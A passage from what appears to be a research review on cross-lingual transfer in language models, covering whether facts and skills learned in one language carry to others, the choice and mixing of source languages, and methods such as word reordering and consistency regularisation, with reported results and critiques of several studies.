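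Newer models can also use a fact in the prompt when it is written in a different language from the question. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language, and asked a question that only the second article answered. The answer was more recent than the models' training data. For most of the larger models, it made little or no difference whether the question was in English or in the language of the second article. The three models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

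A search engine does not fully solve the problem, although Bajpai and colleagues regard recall without search as less important in practice. When Ki and colleagues altered the English article so that it disagreed with the one in the other language, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Two people who ask the same thing in Korean and in English can therefore still get different answers.

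### The case for scattered answers

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that most facts transfer between languages, but that the model becomes less confident of them. One of their examples is the founding year of the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharati, 1992, which comes from a Hindi Wikipedia article. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers reliably in Hindi. Its answers in other languages vary, but in one test they averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. They argue that a model with no access to the fact would be guessing, and its answers could fall anywhere over many centuries.

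They describe the two possibilities in one model. Each possible answer to a question has a score, and z is the list of these scores in the source language. The model picks an answer with probabilities

softmax(α_s z),

where the softmax function turns scores into probabilities and a larger α_s makes the model favour the highest-scoring answer more strongly. In the target language there are two cases:

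- If the error is unbiased, the probabilities are softmax(α_t z). The scores are the same, but α_t is smaller, so the answers are more scattered.
- If the error is biased, the probabilities are softmax(α_t z_b), where z_b is a different list with a different answer at the top.

π is the share of questions in the unbiased case. In an example with three possible answers, α_t is half of α_s in the unbiased column.

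| | Source language | Target, unbiased | Target, biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer (%) | 80.0 | 58.6 | 20.0 |
| Wrong answer A (%) | 10.0 | 20.7 | 60.0 |
| Wrong answer B (%) | 10.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 |
| One answer from each language agrees (%) | – | 51 | 24 |
| Most common of many answers agrees (%) | – | Nearly 100 | Nearly 0 |

The last row shows where the two views make different predictions. If the model's answers are merely scattered, asking many times and taking the most common answer should remove the gap. If the model's most common answer is different in the target language, repetition makes the disagreement more certain.

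The model also predicts that a fact known with confidence in the source language should survive the change of language. In the unbiased case, with p the probability of the top answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers and γ = α_t / α_s, the probability of that answer in the target language is at least

1 / [1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) · ((1 − p)/p)^γ].

With 11 possible answers and γ = 0.5, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 raises this minimum from 49 to 76 per cent.

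To test these predictions, the researchers took ten answers to each question in ECLeKTic and in Chua and colleagues' mixed-language set from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and DeepSeek-R1. On both datasets, the source and target answers became more similar as the researchers pooled more of them. Answers in the two languages also agreed more often when the model was confident in the source language. The researchers estimate π at about 0.90 for ECLeKTic and 0.95 for the mixed-language questions. They conclude that the main cause of the gap is lower confidence in the target language, rather than a barrier.

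### What the gains from pooling show

The paper also reports gains of up to 12 points, but these come from a different method. Instead of pooling several answers, the researchers put the question and up to five translations of it into one prompt and took a single answer. They left out translations in the script of the source language, so that the prompt would not give away the original name. The table shows the percentage of ECLeKTic questions that each model got right in both languages:

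| Model | Question alone | With five translations | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3 | 55.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 32.5 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 54.8 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7 | 35.7 | 36.2 |

DeepSeek gained 12 points from several translations of the question, while the other four models gained between 3.5 and 5.1. Piratla and colleagues suggest that several translations could help by averaging out random errors. They could equally help a model that has a barrier between some languages, since one of the translations may contain a form of the name that the model recognises. DeepSeek gained just as much from translating the question into English, which involves no averaging.

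The method also needs accurate translations, which here came from the benchmark itself. The method sometimes lowered scores. On questions from the Hebrew and Indonesian Wikipedias asked in those two languages, GPT-5's score fell from 46.6 to 31.0, although this comparison uses only about 60 source questions.

### How reliable is the estimate of 90 per cent?

For ECLeKTic, the researchers used a multilingual embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors. For each question, they measured the distance between the average of the ten source-language vectors and the average of all the vectors from the eleven target languages. They compared this with the typical distance between correct answers in different languages, which is above zero because the wording differs. They counted a question as unbiased if its distance fell within the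 margin of error around that typical distance.

The distance would shrink with more answers even if every error were biased. With N independent answers from each language, the expected squared distance between the averages is

‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + (v_s + v_t)/N,

where μ_s and μ_t are the true centres of the answers and v_s and v_t measure how widely they scatter. The second term shrinks as N grows whether or not the centres coincide. The steady decline that Piratla and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence, and their conclusion depends on how close the averages end up.

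Averaging over eleven languages can also hide a barrier. If a model answers correctly in nine languages but gives the same wrong answer every time in Japanese and Korean, the average may still be close to the source answer. Separate estimates for each language would be more informative, since the hardness-adjusted score on ECLeKTic is much lower between languages with different scripts.

The most important problem is that π is a share of all the questions, including those on which the languages never disagreed, rather than a share of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 59.9 per cent of the ECLeKTic questions right in the source language and 49.0 per cent in the target languages, a gap of 10.9 points. If 10 per cent of the questions are biased, they account for nearly the whole gap if the model gets them all right in the source language and wrong in the others, but for none of it if the model gets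 them wrong in every language. So a π of 0.90 is compatible with either view.

The same objection applies to the 95 per cent figure for the mixed-language questions, which cover only English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. The scoring of these questions is also lenient. If a model chooses option A in seven of ten attempts at the original question but in only three of ten at the mixed version, where it usually chooses B, this counts as 0.4 of a disagreement instead of a whole one.

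Some of the apparently biased cases are translation errors, so the true share of biased questions would be smaller. In one, the Chinese translation called the Rock Basement festival "Rock Cellar", and the model answered correctly once it had the right name.

The best support for Piratla and colleagues comes from questions whose answer is a year, because these can be scored for accuracy without an embedding model. Pooling raised accuracy in the target languages until the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models shown. But only about 70 source questions have a year as their answer, so a gap of several points could have gone undetected.

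### Can both views be right?

The two sides partly answer different questions, since scatter describes the errors and a barrier is a possible cause of them. If a model can retrieve a fact only weakly from another language, the right answer may be slightly more probable than the alternatives, and the model's answers will scatter around it. Piratla and colleagues say they do not know why answers vary more in the target language.

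This also makes their results easier to reconcile with the pretraining experiments in which invented facts hardly transferred between languages. Those experiments used smaller models and rare facts. The models that Piratla and colleagues tested may have seen some of the ECLeKTic facts in several languages during training, and Oji and colleagues showed for Persian that such exposure can be mistaken for transfer. A few mentions in Hebrew could be enough to make the right answer the most probable one in Hebrew without making its probability high.

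Two further results suggest that large models have imperfect access to facts rather than none. Piratla and colleagues found that leaving names in their source-language form, while translating the rest of the question, recovered 60 to 70 per cent of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost on ECLeKTic. The main difficulty therefore seems to be linking the translated name to the fact. Bajpai and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash has a hardness-adjusted score of 60.4 on ECLeKTic when it answers directly and 81.7 when it can reason first. About 96 per cent of that reasoning is in English, even when the question isn't, which may give the model another way to retrieve the fact.

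The agent tasks give evidence of both kinds of error. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was 14.0 points on a single attempt but 9.1 when one success in three attempts was enough, so some of its failures were inconsistent. By Caciolai and colleagues' figures, about 70 per cent of the failures they attribute to Claude itself were on tasks that it solved on another attempt in the same language. For most of the other agents, extra attempts did not narrow the gap, and they failed the same tasks every time. Claude's results may therefore not apply to weaker models, and Piratla and colleagues' main tests included no small open models.

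A more decisive experiment would combine the two approaches by pretraining models on invented facts in one language, then asking about each fact many times in another. If the right answer was usually the most common one, the facts would be transferring, but weakly. If it was no more common than the wrong answers, the model would have no usable access to the facts from the second language, and pooling its answers would not help.

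## Does training on a different language, or on several, reduce the gap?

The cheapest change is to label the same number of examples in a language other than English. Turc and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT and mT5 on each of the 15 languages of XNLI in turn. The training sets have the same size and content, because 14 of them are machine translations of the English one. The table compares each source language with English by the researchers' preferred ratio (transferred score over target-trained score), as a percentage averaged over all 15 targets:

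| Source language | mBERT (points) | mT5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| German | +2.0 | +2.2 |
| Russian | +1.6 | +2.5 |
| Bulgarian | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| Chinese | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Swahili | −2.9 | +0.5 |
| Urdu | −11.4 | −0.7 |

English itself reached 91.3 per cent with mBERT and 95.6 with mT5, so training on German closed about half of the remaining gap in mT5 and also beat training on English in all 13 of the other target languages. But every figure in a column depends on the same English baseline, so an unlucky seed for that baseline would make all the alternatives look better. On a paraphrase test, where the researchers averaged three runs, German beat English by 1.3 points with mBERT and 1.0 with mT5.

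Oddly, a machine translation of the English data works better than the original. Turc and colleagues suspected that translation errors might act as useful noise, so they trained on the small XNLI test set, for which human translations exist. German beat English by 1.2 points with human translations and 0.6 with machine ones, which makes errors an unlikely cause. This check doesn't rule out that training on translated text helps whatever the language, because the XNLI test data are also translations in every language but English.

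The ranking also depends on the task and the model. In question answering, training on Russian scored 2.8 points higher than training on English with mBERT, but 4.2 points lower with mT5. Russian was ahead again, by 1.6 points, with a version of mT5 that had much less pretraining, spread evenly over its languages.

### Matching the source to the target

de Vries, Wieling and Nissim (2022), in *Make the Best of Cross-lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned XLM-R to tag parts of speech in 65 source languages and tested each model on 105 target languages. Average accuracy was 94.1 per cent in the source language and 57.4 in the others. English ranked 19th as a source, with 62.4 per cent. Romanian came first with 67.2, so switching from English to the best single source gained 4.8 points on average. A regression estimated how much each property of a language pair matters when the others stay the same:

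| Property | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Target language in pretraining | +19.2 |
| Most different basic vocabulary, compared with most similar | −12.7 |
| Both languages in pretraining (additional effect) | +7.4 |
| Same language family | +6.8 |
| Source language in pretraining | +5.6 |
| Same type of writing system | +3.6 |
| Same writing system | +1.4 |
| Same order of subject, object and verb | +1.3 |

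The vocabulary measure compares the sounds of 40 common words. The small effect of word order is surprising after the parsing experiments, but the regression measures only the variation that word order explains beyond vocabulary and family, and it includes only the order of subject, object and verb. (The standard errors printed for the third and fourth effects, 7.4 and 6.8, are presumably misprints, since the paper also calls both effects significant.) The target language accounted for more than three times as much of the variation as the source, which limits how much the choice of source can improve transfer.

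The same study found that training on fewer examples can improve transfer. Beyond 10,000 examples, average accuracy across languages began to fall while accuracy in the source language kept rising, a case of overfitting to the source language. For German and Russian, two of the languages with the most data, 1,250 examples gave the best average.

A developer with one target language in mind can also let the model pick the source. Ebrahimi, Wiemerslage and von der Wense (2025), in *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer*, do this in three steps:

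1. Run unlabelled text in the target language and in each candidate source language through the model, and take every token's vector from the eighth layer.
2. For each target token, find the five source tokens with the closest vectors. For the French *probablement*, they include the Italian *probabilmente*, the English *likely* and the Slovenian *verjetno*.
3. Count how often each source dataset supplies a neighbour, and rank the datasets by their totals.

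The new method chose better training datasets than LangRank, an older method that relies on word overlap and known features of the languages. When the candidates included datasets with as few as 500 sentences, XLM-R taggers trained on the new method's top five choices averaged 75.7 per cent, against 60.1 for LangRank's. When every candidate had at least 15,000 sentences, the averages were 78.4 and 76.0. Most of the larger gain therefore seems to come from avoiding bad datasets. In entity recognition, the new method led by 1.5 to 2.6 points in the same two comparisons.

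The paper also reports good rankings from only 25 examples of the target language. Each example was a single token sampled from a whole dataset, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for a language with only a few sentences of text. They did not compare their choices with English, the usual default, so the gain over it is unknown.

### What a second language could teach

A second source language could do something that a better single source can't, which is to show the model that a cue is unreliable. In the toy example of under-specification, the model gives weight a to a cue from position and 1 − a to a cue from meaning, and source-language data can't settle a because both cues always equal the label y. Suppose now that a share q of the training examples comes from a second language, in which the position cue reverses. The model's score for those examples is y(1 − 2a), and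 with the usual logistic loss the average loss is

(1 − q) log(1 + e^(−1)) + q log(1 + e^(−(1 − 2a))).

Its slope with respect to a is

2q / (1 + e^(1 − 2a)).

The slope is proportional to q, the share of second-language examples, so it is zero when q is zero. When q is above zero, the slope is positive and training lowers a, which moves weight from position to meaning. A small share of second-language examples therefore also works, but more slowly.

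A second language may help because it breaks cues that hold throughout the English examples, rather than because it adds training data. If so, replacing some of the English examples with examples in the second language should improve transfer more than adding further English examples. The benefit should also extend to languages absent from training, but only those that break the same cues. Training on English and Spanish together, for example, should not reduce a model's reliance on the Latin alphabet, because both languages use it.

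### Separating the second language from the extra data

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, tested the first prediction directly. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives average accuracy on 500 problems in each of 11 languages:

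| Training problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 in English | 54.2 |
| 2,000 in English | 55.8 |
| 1,000 in English and their Russian translations | 57.9 |
| 3,000 in English | 57.1 |
| 1,000 in English and their Russian and French translations | 58.4 |

Adding the Russian problems raised the score by 3.6 points, whereas adding more English problems would have raised it by 1.6. With three sets of problems, the gain was 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 for English alone. The gain therefore comes partly from extra data and partly from the added languages, and the share due to extra data grows as more problems are added. Russian is one of the 11 test languages, but its own score would have to rise by more than 22 points to produce the whole 2-point advantage over extra English.

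Another result from the same study doesn't fit the toy example so well. Russian translations of the English problems helped more than different problems in Russian, even though either kind should expose an unreliable cue and different problems offer more variety. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from training on the same problem in two languages.

In the main test, where the prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question, the bilingual version led the English-only version by 3.7 points. Without that instruction, the lead was only 0.6 points (58.4 against 57.8), and the English-only model wrote in a language other than the question's 76 per cent of the time. It could evidently understand most of the questions but was worse at working through them in the language they were asked in. The Russian problems mainly improved that second ability.

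Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, also kept the total number of examples constant. They tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 4,640 requests and responses, and replaced about 40 of the English ones with examples in five other languages. Answers improved in those five languages and in six others that were not in the tuning data. When they split the same number of examples among more languages, results in the unseen languages improved until there were three or four tuning languages, then levelled off. At that point, another language model rated the answers almost as highly as those of a model tuned entirely on the target language. PaLM 2 answered in the language of the request even after tuning on a single language, so the improvement did not come just from correcting answers in the wrong language.

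Lim, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysis of Multi-Source Language Training in Cross-Lingual Transfer* that training on several source languages makes a model's representations of different languages mix more, as the account predicts. However, they found that an arbitrary combination of source languages does not reliably improve performance.

In *Budget-Xfer*, Idris, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) recommend always using several source languages, but their evidence is weaker than the 288 training runs suggest. They set a fixed budget of labelled sentences and compared the most similar single source with mixtures of five, with Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili as target languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mixtures averaged 0.572 and the single source 0.472. But the single source often ran out of sentences and used only 57 per cent of the budget on average. In the one case where they report that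 it filled the budget, sentiment analysis in Swahili with Hausa as the source, it scored 0.553 and beat every mixture. Idris and colleagues attribute the overall difference mainly to this shortage of data. That may overstate the effect of the shortage on entity recognition, where raising the budget from 10,000 to 15,000 sentences did not improve the scores.

### When unseen languages match direct training

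The broadest results on adding languages come from Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and on API calling (turning a request into a correctly formatted command for another program). Adding one language to English raised median accuracy as follows:

| Tested on | API calling (points) | Mathematics (points) |
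|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 | +8.4 |
| Other non-English languages | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 |

They then tested whether training on several other languages can replace training on the target language. They trained one model on English and the target language, and others on four, six or nine languages that did not include the target. For Spanish and Japanese, the models trained on six or nine languages matched or beat the directly trained model in every case, and those trained on four did so in 87.5 per cent of cases. For Bengali and Swahili, even training on nine other languages matched direct training in only 62.5 per cent of cases and never beat it. The percentages imply eight cases per group (two languages, two tasks and the larger model of each family), so 62.5 per cent is five out of eight. "Matched" means that a statistical test found no difference, and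 with 250 mathematics problems such a test can miss a gap of several points.

Adding languages also added training examples in Dhaliwal and colleagues' study, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety. They argue that it does, because every language had the same number of examples, 10,000 in mathematics. But the model trained on nine other languages had 90,000 mathematics examples in total, while the directly trained model had 20,000. The extra examples are translations of the same problems, so they add less than new problems would, but the study's design doesn't show how much less. The study gives developers who can afford to translate a training set into nine languages good reason to do so, but it is weak evidence about why this works.

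Their regression suggests that including the target language in training still matters more than the number of training languages. Including it is associated with 8.9 points higher accuracy, compared with about 3.6 points, by the fitted formula, for going from one training language to ten.

### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, held the amount of training constant across languages. They started from nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and gave each run 500 steps of 64 computer-generated puzzles in arithmetic, logic, geometry and similar subjects. Some runs used one of 11 languages, and others mixed all 11.

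The reward for a solution was

r = c(1 + f/2 + l/2),

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if the format is right, and l is 1 if the model reasoned in the desired language. Under the *English reward*, that language was English whatever the language of the problem. Under the *native reward*, it was the language of the problem. A correct, well-formatted answer thus earned 2 if the reasoning was in the desired language and 1.5 if it was not.

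These are the average gains over the starting models, in points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training, with the English reward:

| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on English | Trained on the best other language | Trained on all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 21.8 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 23.2 |
| Russian | 26.9 | 21.1 | 23.4 (Spanish) | 24.2 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 22.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 24.0 |
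| Telugu | 31.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 22.6 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 20.7 |

Most of the improvement from training on one language carries over to others. English is not the best source for any target language, and for Swahili it is the worst of the ten alternatives. Training on the target language matters most for Telugu and Swahili, where the best other single source scores 8 and 12 points lower, respectively. Swahili is also the weakest source for most other languages, although training on it still improves results in all of them.

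Italian and Korean were in none of the training sets, so they allow a fair test of whether variety helps. Training on the mixture of 11 languages gained 24.2 points in Italian and 26.6 in Korean, compared with 22.1 and 23.5 for English alone. The amount of training was equal, so extra data cannot explain the difference. But Spanish alone gained 25.8 points in Italian, so one well-chosen language can do better than a mixture. On kinds of puzzle that were not in training, the mixture had no advantage over English. It gained 8.7 and 9.7 points, compared with 9.2 and 9.7 for English.

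Results with the native reward most clearly support the idea that training on a second language resolves an ambiguity. Under this reward, a model trained only on Swahili problems scores the same whether it learns to "reason in Swahili" or "reason in the language of the problem". When given problems in other languages, models trained on one language reasoned in the training language 51 per cent of the time and in the language of the problem 35 per cent. Models trained on all 11 languages consistently used the language of the problem, even when that language was absent from training. Adding a second source language similarly corrected the language of summaries and titles.

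Reasoning in English usually gave better answers. On the languages used in training, models trained with the English reward scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than those trained with the native reward, depending on the model, and the difference was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French or German. The researchers could use the native reward only where a model already reasoned in the desired language at least 2.5 per cent of the time, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces.

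Training without English can also damage abilities that the model already had. Three post-trained Qwen3 models lost 14 to 21 points on average on hard mathematics problems in languages other than the training language. Training on English problems avoided most of this loss, and training on the mixture avoided less. Training on Swahili or Telugu also severely reduced these models' scores on puzzles with English content, while their scores in the training language held up. Each run used a single seed. The researchers also did not tune the settings for each language, so some of the losses may be avoidable.

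### A few examples in the target language

Even a small amount of labelled data in the target language helps considerably. Lauscher and colleagues found in 2020 that further fine-tuning multilingual encoders on a few target-language examples was "surprisingly effective across the board."

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) replaced 2,000 English items in a 24,000-item training set with Tamil items from four tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 7.9 points, but Tamil accuracy did not change on mathematics or on deciding when to use a tool, for which there were no Tamil examples. English examples of those two tasks raised Tamil accuracy from 55.7 to 84.3 per cent on mathematics and from 70.7 to 91.3 per cent on deciding when to use a tool. So English examples can teach the task and a few Tamil examples can improve how the model handles the language, but neither can replace the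 other.

Training on English task data can also lower accuracy in other languages in a way that an English test would hardly detect. In the same study, training on English examples of a retrieval task lowered accuracy in Tamil from 93.7 to 67.0 per cent, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points. Adding target-language data is not always necessary. It gained at most 2.3 points in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, and for Google's Gemma 4 it made no difference beyond noise in any language, including Swahili.

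How much multilingual data is worth collecting depends on the task. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (2025) kept the English data fixed and added up to 75,000 multilingual examples, and mathematical reasoning benefited much more than other tasks did. Because the total amount of data grew, this shows the value of adding multilingual data but not of replacing English data with it.

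### Translating the training set or the question

Machine translation can supply labelled data in the target language without new annotation. On questions that require combining several facts, *XHotpotQA* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answer when given one example in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on English lowered the score to 28.5, while fine-tuning on translated data raised it to 53.4. These figures come from earlier runs and could not be recomputed because some of the original outputs were missing.

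Translation helps less when a model already transfers well. For tagging tasks such as entity recognition, translating the training data also means moving each label to the matching words in the translation, which introduces errors. *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025) found that direct transfer from English works best with the large version of XLM-R, and that translated training data remain useful for weaker models.

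For a known target language, translated data also work better when they are not spread over several languages. *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) trained models that match sentences to images. After fine-tuning on English alone, the models did little better than chance in other languages, and machine-translated task data gave the best average results. When ordinary translated sentences were used instead of task data, training on English and the target language worked better than training on the same number of sentences spread over several languages, except for Indonesian. This does not contradict the results of Shaham and colleagues, who tested languages that were absent from tuning. Tuning on several languages is most useful when the developer doesn't know which languages people will use.

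The remaining option is to translate the user's question into English without changing the model. This requires no training data, but a translation error changes the question. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that English translations helped models with limited multilingual ability match claims with existing fact-checks. When the models also reasoned step by step, translation improved almost all of them only marginally. This agrees with the results on factual recall, where translating the question helped DeepSeek-R1 but not GPT-5.

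Translating only part of the prompt can work better than translating all of it. In *Beyond English* (2025), partial translation beat the original prompt in 90 per cent of the languages tested, and helped most in languages with little pretraining text. A few worked examples in the user's language may make translation unnecessary. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) compared the two methods for languages with few resources, and found that translating the question into English beat the examples only some of the time.

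## Can a model be made to learn less of what is specific to its training language?

A developer who has labelled examples only in English can still try to stop a model from relying on English word order or English tokens. The developer can hide or disrupt these features during training, reward the model for treating translations alike, or limit how English training changes its weights. In the better-controlled comparisons, these methods usually raise scores in other languages by only a point or two. Many also need something from the target language, such as a dictionary or grammatical tags, which the least-resourced languages often lack.

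### Encoding less word order

Ahmad and colleagues removed direction from their parsers but kept distance. In *On the Importance of Word Order Information in Cross-lingual Sequence Labeling*, Liu, Winata and colleagues (2020) removed more word-order information from models that label each word in a sentence. Their order-reduced model is a self-attention encoder without position embeddings. Each layer keeps some order information through a filter that covers three neighbouring words at a time. The model can distinguish "cute puppy" from "puppy cute", but has little information about where the phrase is in the sentence.

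With ordinary word embeddings, this model tagged parts of speech in the target languages with 53.1 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 43.6 per cent for an encoder with full position information and 44.1 per cent for a direction-free encoder like Ahmad and colleagues'. Accuracy in English did not fall. When the models used mBERT's word vectors instead, its lead over the encoder with full position information shrank to 2.1 points, perhaps because those vectors already reflect the whole sentence.

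Removing too much order is also harmful. The table shows scores for slot filling, which means picking out the details of a command, such as "for 9 pm" in "set an alarm for 9 pm". The models trained on English, with word embeddings:

| Order information available | Spanish | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 62.7 | 22.3 |
| Three neighbouring words | 66.8 | 25.5 |
| Only the order of the labels | 58.3 | 20.4 |
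| None | 39.7 | 13.5 |

A model with no information about word order performs far worse than one with all of it. When Liu and colleagues widened the filter to ten words, their model lost its advantage over the ordinary encoder. The advantage also shrinks once the training data include some target-language examples, since an ordinary encoder can then learn the new word order.

Shuffling the words of the English training sentences is a cruder way to make position unreliable. It raised the ordinary encoder's average slot-filling score by 1.5 points but lowered its tagging accuracy in the target languages by 8.9 points. Its tagging accuracy in English also fell by 6 points, so the model had evidently lost information it needed in every language.

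These methods suit models that learn a task from scratch. A pretrained encoder such as mBERT already depends on its position embeddings, so Liu and colleagues froze them during fine-tuning to stop them from adapting to English word order. Average tagging accuracy in the target languages rose from 75.1 to 76.0 per cent. Over a third of that gain comes from Arabic, where accuracy rose from 27.7 to 36.9 per cent. Entity recognition improved by 0.6 points and slot filling by 1.5. The gains may be small because the other layers can still learn to use the frozen embeddings in an English way. When Li and colleagues repeated the method for parsing in 2025, the average share of words linked to the right head was 72.9 per cent with or without it.

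### Rearranging the sentences

Another approach is to rewrite the English training sentences in the word order of the target language. Arviv, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer through Subtree-Aware Word Reordering*, do this as follows:

1. Parse the English sentence, so that every word is linked to its head.
2. In a collection of parsed target-language sentences, count how often one kind of phrase comes before another under the same kind of head. If objects precede verbs more than half the time, "object before verb" becomes a rule.
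3. Start at the main verb and rearrange it and its phrases to satisfy all the rules, keeping the words of each phrase together. If no order satisfies every rule, leave that part alone.
4. Repeat inside each phrase.

If the target language puts verbs last and prepositions after their nouns, the rules reorder "She put the book on the table" in two ways. They place the subject, object and location before the verb, which gives "She the book on the table put". They also place "the table" before "on", which gives "She the book the table on put". *Book* is still the object of *put*, so a model that trains on this sentence can't rely on objects following their verbs.

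The researchers trained XLM-R parsers on the original English sentences, on the reordered ones, or on both. These are the percentages of words with the right head and label:

| Target language | Original | Reordered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 80.6 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| French | 79.2 | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Persian | 52.3 | 40.1 | 52.7 |
| Korean | 46.9 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Thai | 54.5 | 57.7 | 58.0 |
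| Hindi | 49.8 | 50.9 | 53.9 |

Training only on reordered sentences can severely reduce performance. Arviv and colleagues suggest that XLM-R represents reordered English poorly because it learned from English in its normal order. They also point out that the reordering rules are too rigid for languages with flexible word order. Training on both the original and reordered sentences avoids most of the loss and improves performance in the languages more distant from English, though Arabic lost 1.1 points.

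On a second task, turning a spoken-style request into a structured command, training on both versions raised the share of exactly correct answers from 36.9 to 42.9 per cent in Hindi. The share also rose from 52.9 to 59.0 per cent in French, whose word order is close to that of English, so a better match to the target language's word order cannot fully explain the gains. The combined training set is twice as large and contains every sentence in two orders, which makes position a less reliable cue in general, much as adding a second source language does. Training on the original sentences plus copies reordered to follow an unrelated language would show how much the match itself contributes. With mT5 in place of XLM-R, Hindi gained 5.0 points and Thai 2.4, while French and Spanish lost slightly.

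Ji and colleagues work in the other direction and bring the target sentence closer to English. Their encoder receives the words as an unordered set. While it learns the task, it also learns from unlabelled English text which words tend to appear next to each other, and uses this to help determine how much each word influences the others. Given *un*, *chiot* and *mignon* in no order, it should treat them much like "a cute puppy". The method needs no text in the target language. With mBERT's word vectors, it improved parsing by 0.7 points on average and tagging by 0.9 over ordinary mBERT. With older word embeddings, it improved tagging by 3.1 points over the best alternative.

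Li and colleagues leave the English sentences intact and teach the parser the target language's word order as a side task. They first train a small "teacher" network on target-language sentences tagged for part of speech. The teacher uses the tags of a word and its head to predict which of the two comes first. An English-trained parser supplies the heads, so nobody has to annotate them. The main parser then learns from English trees while also learning to reproduce the teacher's predictions for English words. For French, it predicted that a pronoun object precedes its verb 93 per cent of the time, close to the true French figure of 91.

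This raised the share of words with the right head from 72.9 to 74.1 per cent. Part of the gain seems to come from having any side task about word order, because a version that learned to predict English order instead reached 73.4. The full method also needs hand-annotated tags in the target language to reach 74.1. With automatic tags it scored 73.4, the same as the English-order version, which still had hand-annotated tags. Under the same conditions, the reordering method of Arviv and colleagues scored 73.0 for heads alone. When the label also had to be right, it scored 61.3, against 60.5 for mBERT.

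### Mixing languages within a sentence

Code-switching replaces some words with their translations but keeps the word order. With a bilingual dictionary, a program might turn "The shop is shut" into "The tienda is shut" and keep the label. In pretraining, this hardly helped models share facts between English and Arabic, but in fine-tuning the model only has to learn that its answer should not depend on the language of a word.

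Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Cross-Lingual Fine-Tuning*, make that requirement explicit. If p(x) is the model's probability for each possible answer to sentence x, and x′ is the altered sentence, they minimise

task loss + λ [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) + KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x))],

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model is 95 per cent sure that two English sentences contradict each other. If replacing *shop* with *tienda* lowers this to 60 per cent, the penalty is large, even though the model's answer is still right. The researchers also alter sentences by splitting words into different tokens and by adding random noise to the embeddings. A second round of training teaches a new copy of the model to match the first copy's answers on the altered sentences.

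The method raised the large XLM-R's average score on seven tests from 70.0 to 74.9 without using translated sentences, but the comparison is unfair. The 70.0 comes from Hu and colleagues, who did all their tuning on English, whereas Zheng and colleagues chose their models using development sets in every language that had them. On tagging, the large model's baseline of 72.6 is below the 75.6 that the same paper lists for the smaller XLM-R, which suggests a weak baseline rather than a limit of the model. The large model gained 5.9 points on tagging, while the smaller one gained only 0.9.

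For the large model, the gain on natural language inference is probably nearer 1.7 points than the 3.4 in Zheng and colleagues' own comparison. The original XLM-R paper is a better baseline because it also selected models on target-language data. It reported 80.9 per cent, and Zheng and colleagues reached 82.6. The smaller model improved by 2.8 points, with nearly all of the gain coming from the penalty and almost none from the second round.

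### Pulling translations together inside a large model

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, act on how the model represents whole sentences. They fine-tuned adapters for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, and alternated between two kinds of training step. One kind teaches the task. The other takes a batch of translated sentence pairs and minimises

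−log [ exp(sim(h_s, h_t)) / Σ_v exp(sim(h_s, h_v)) ],

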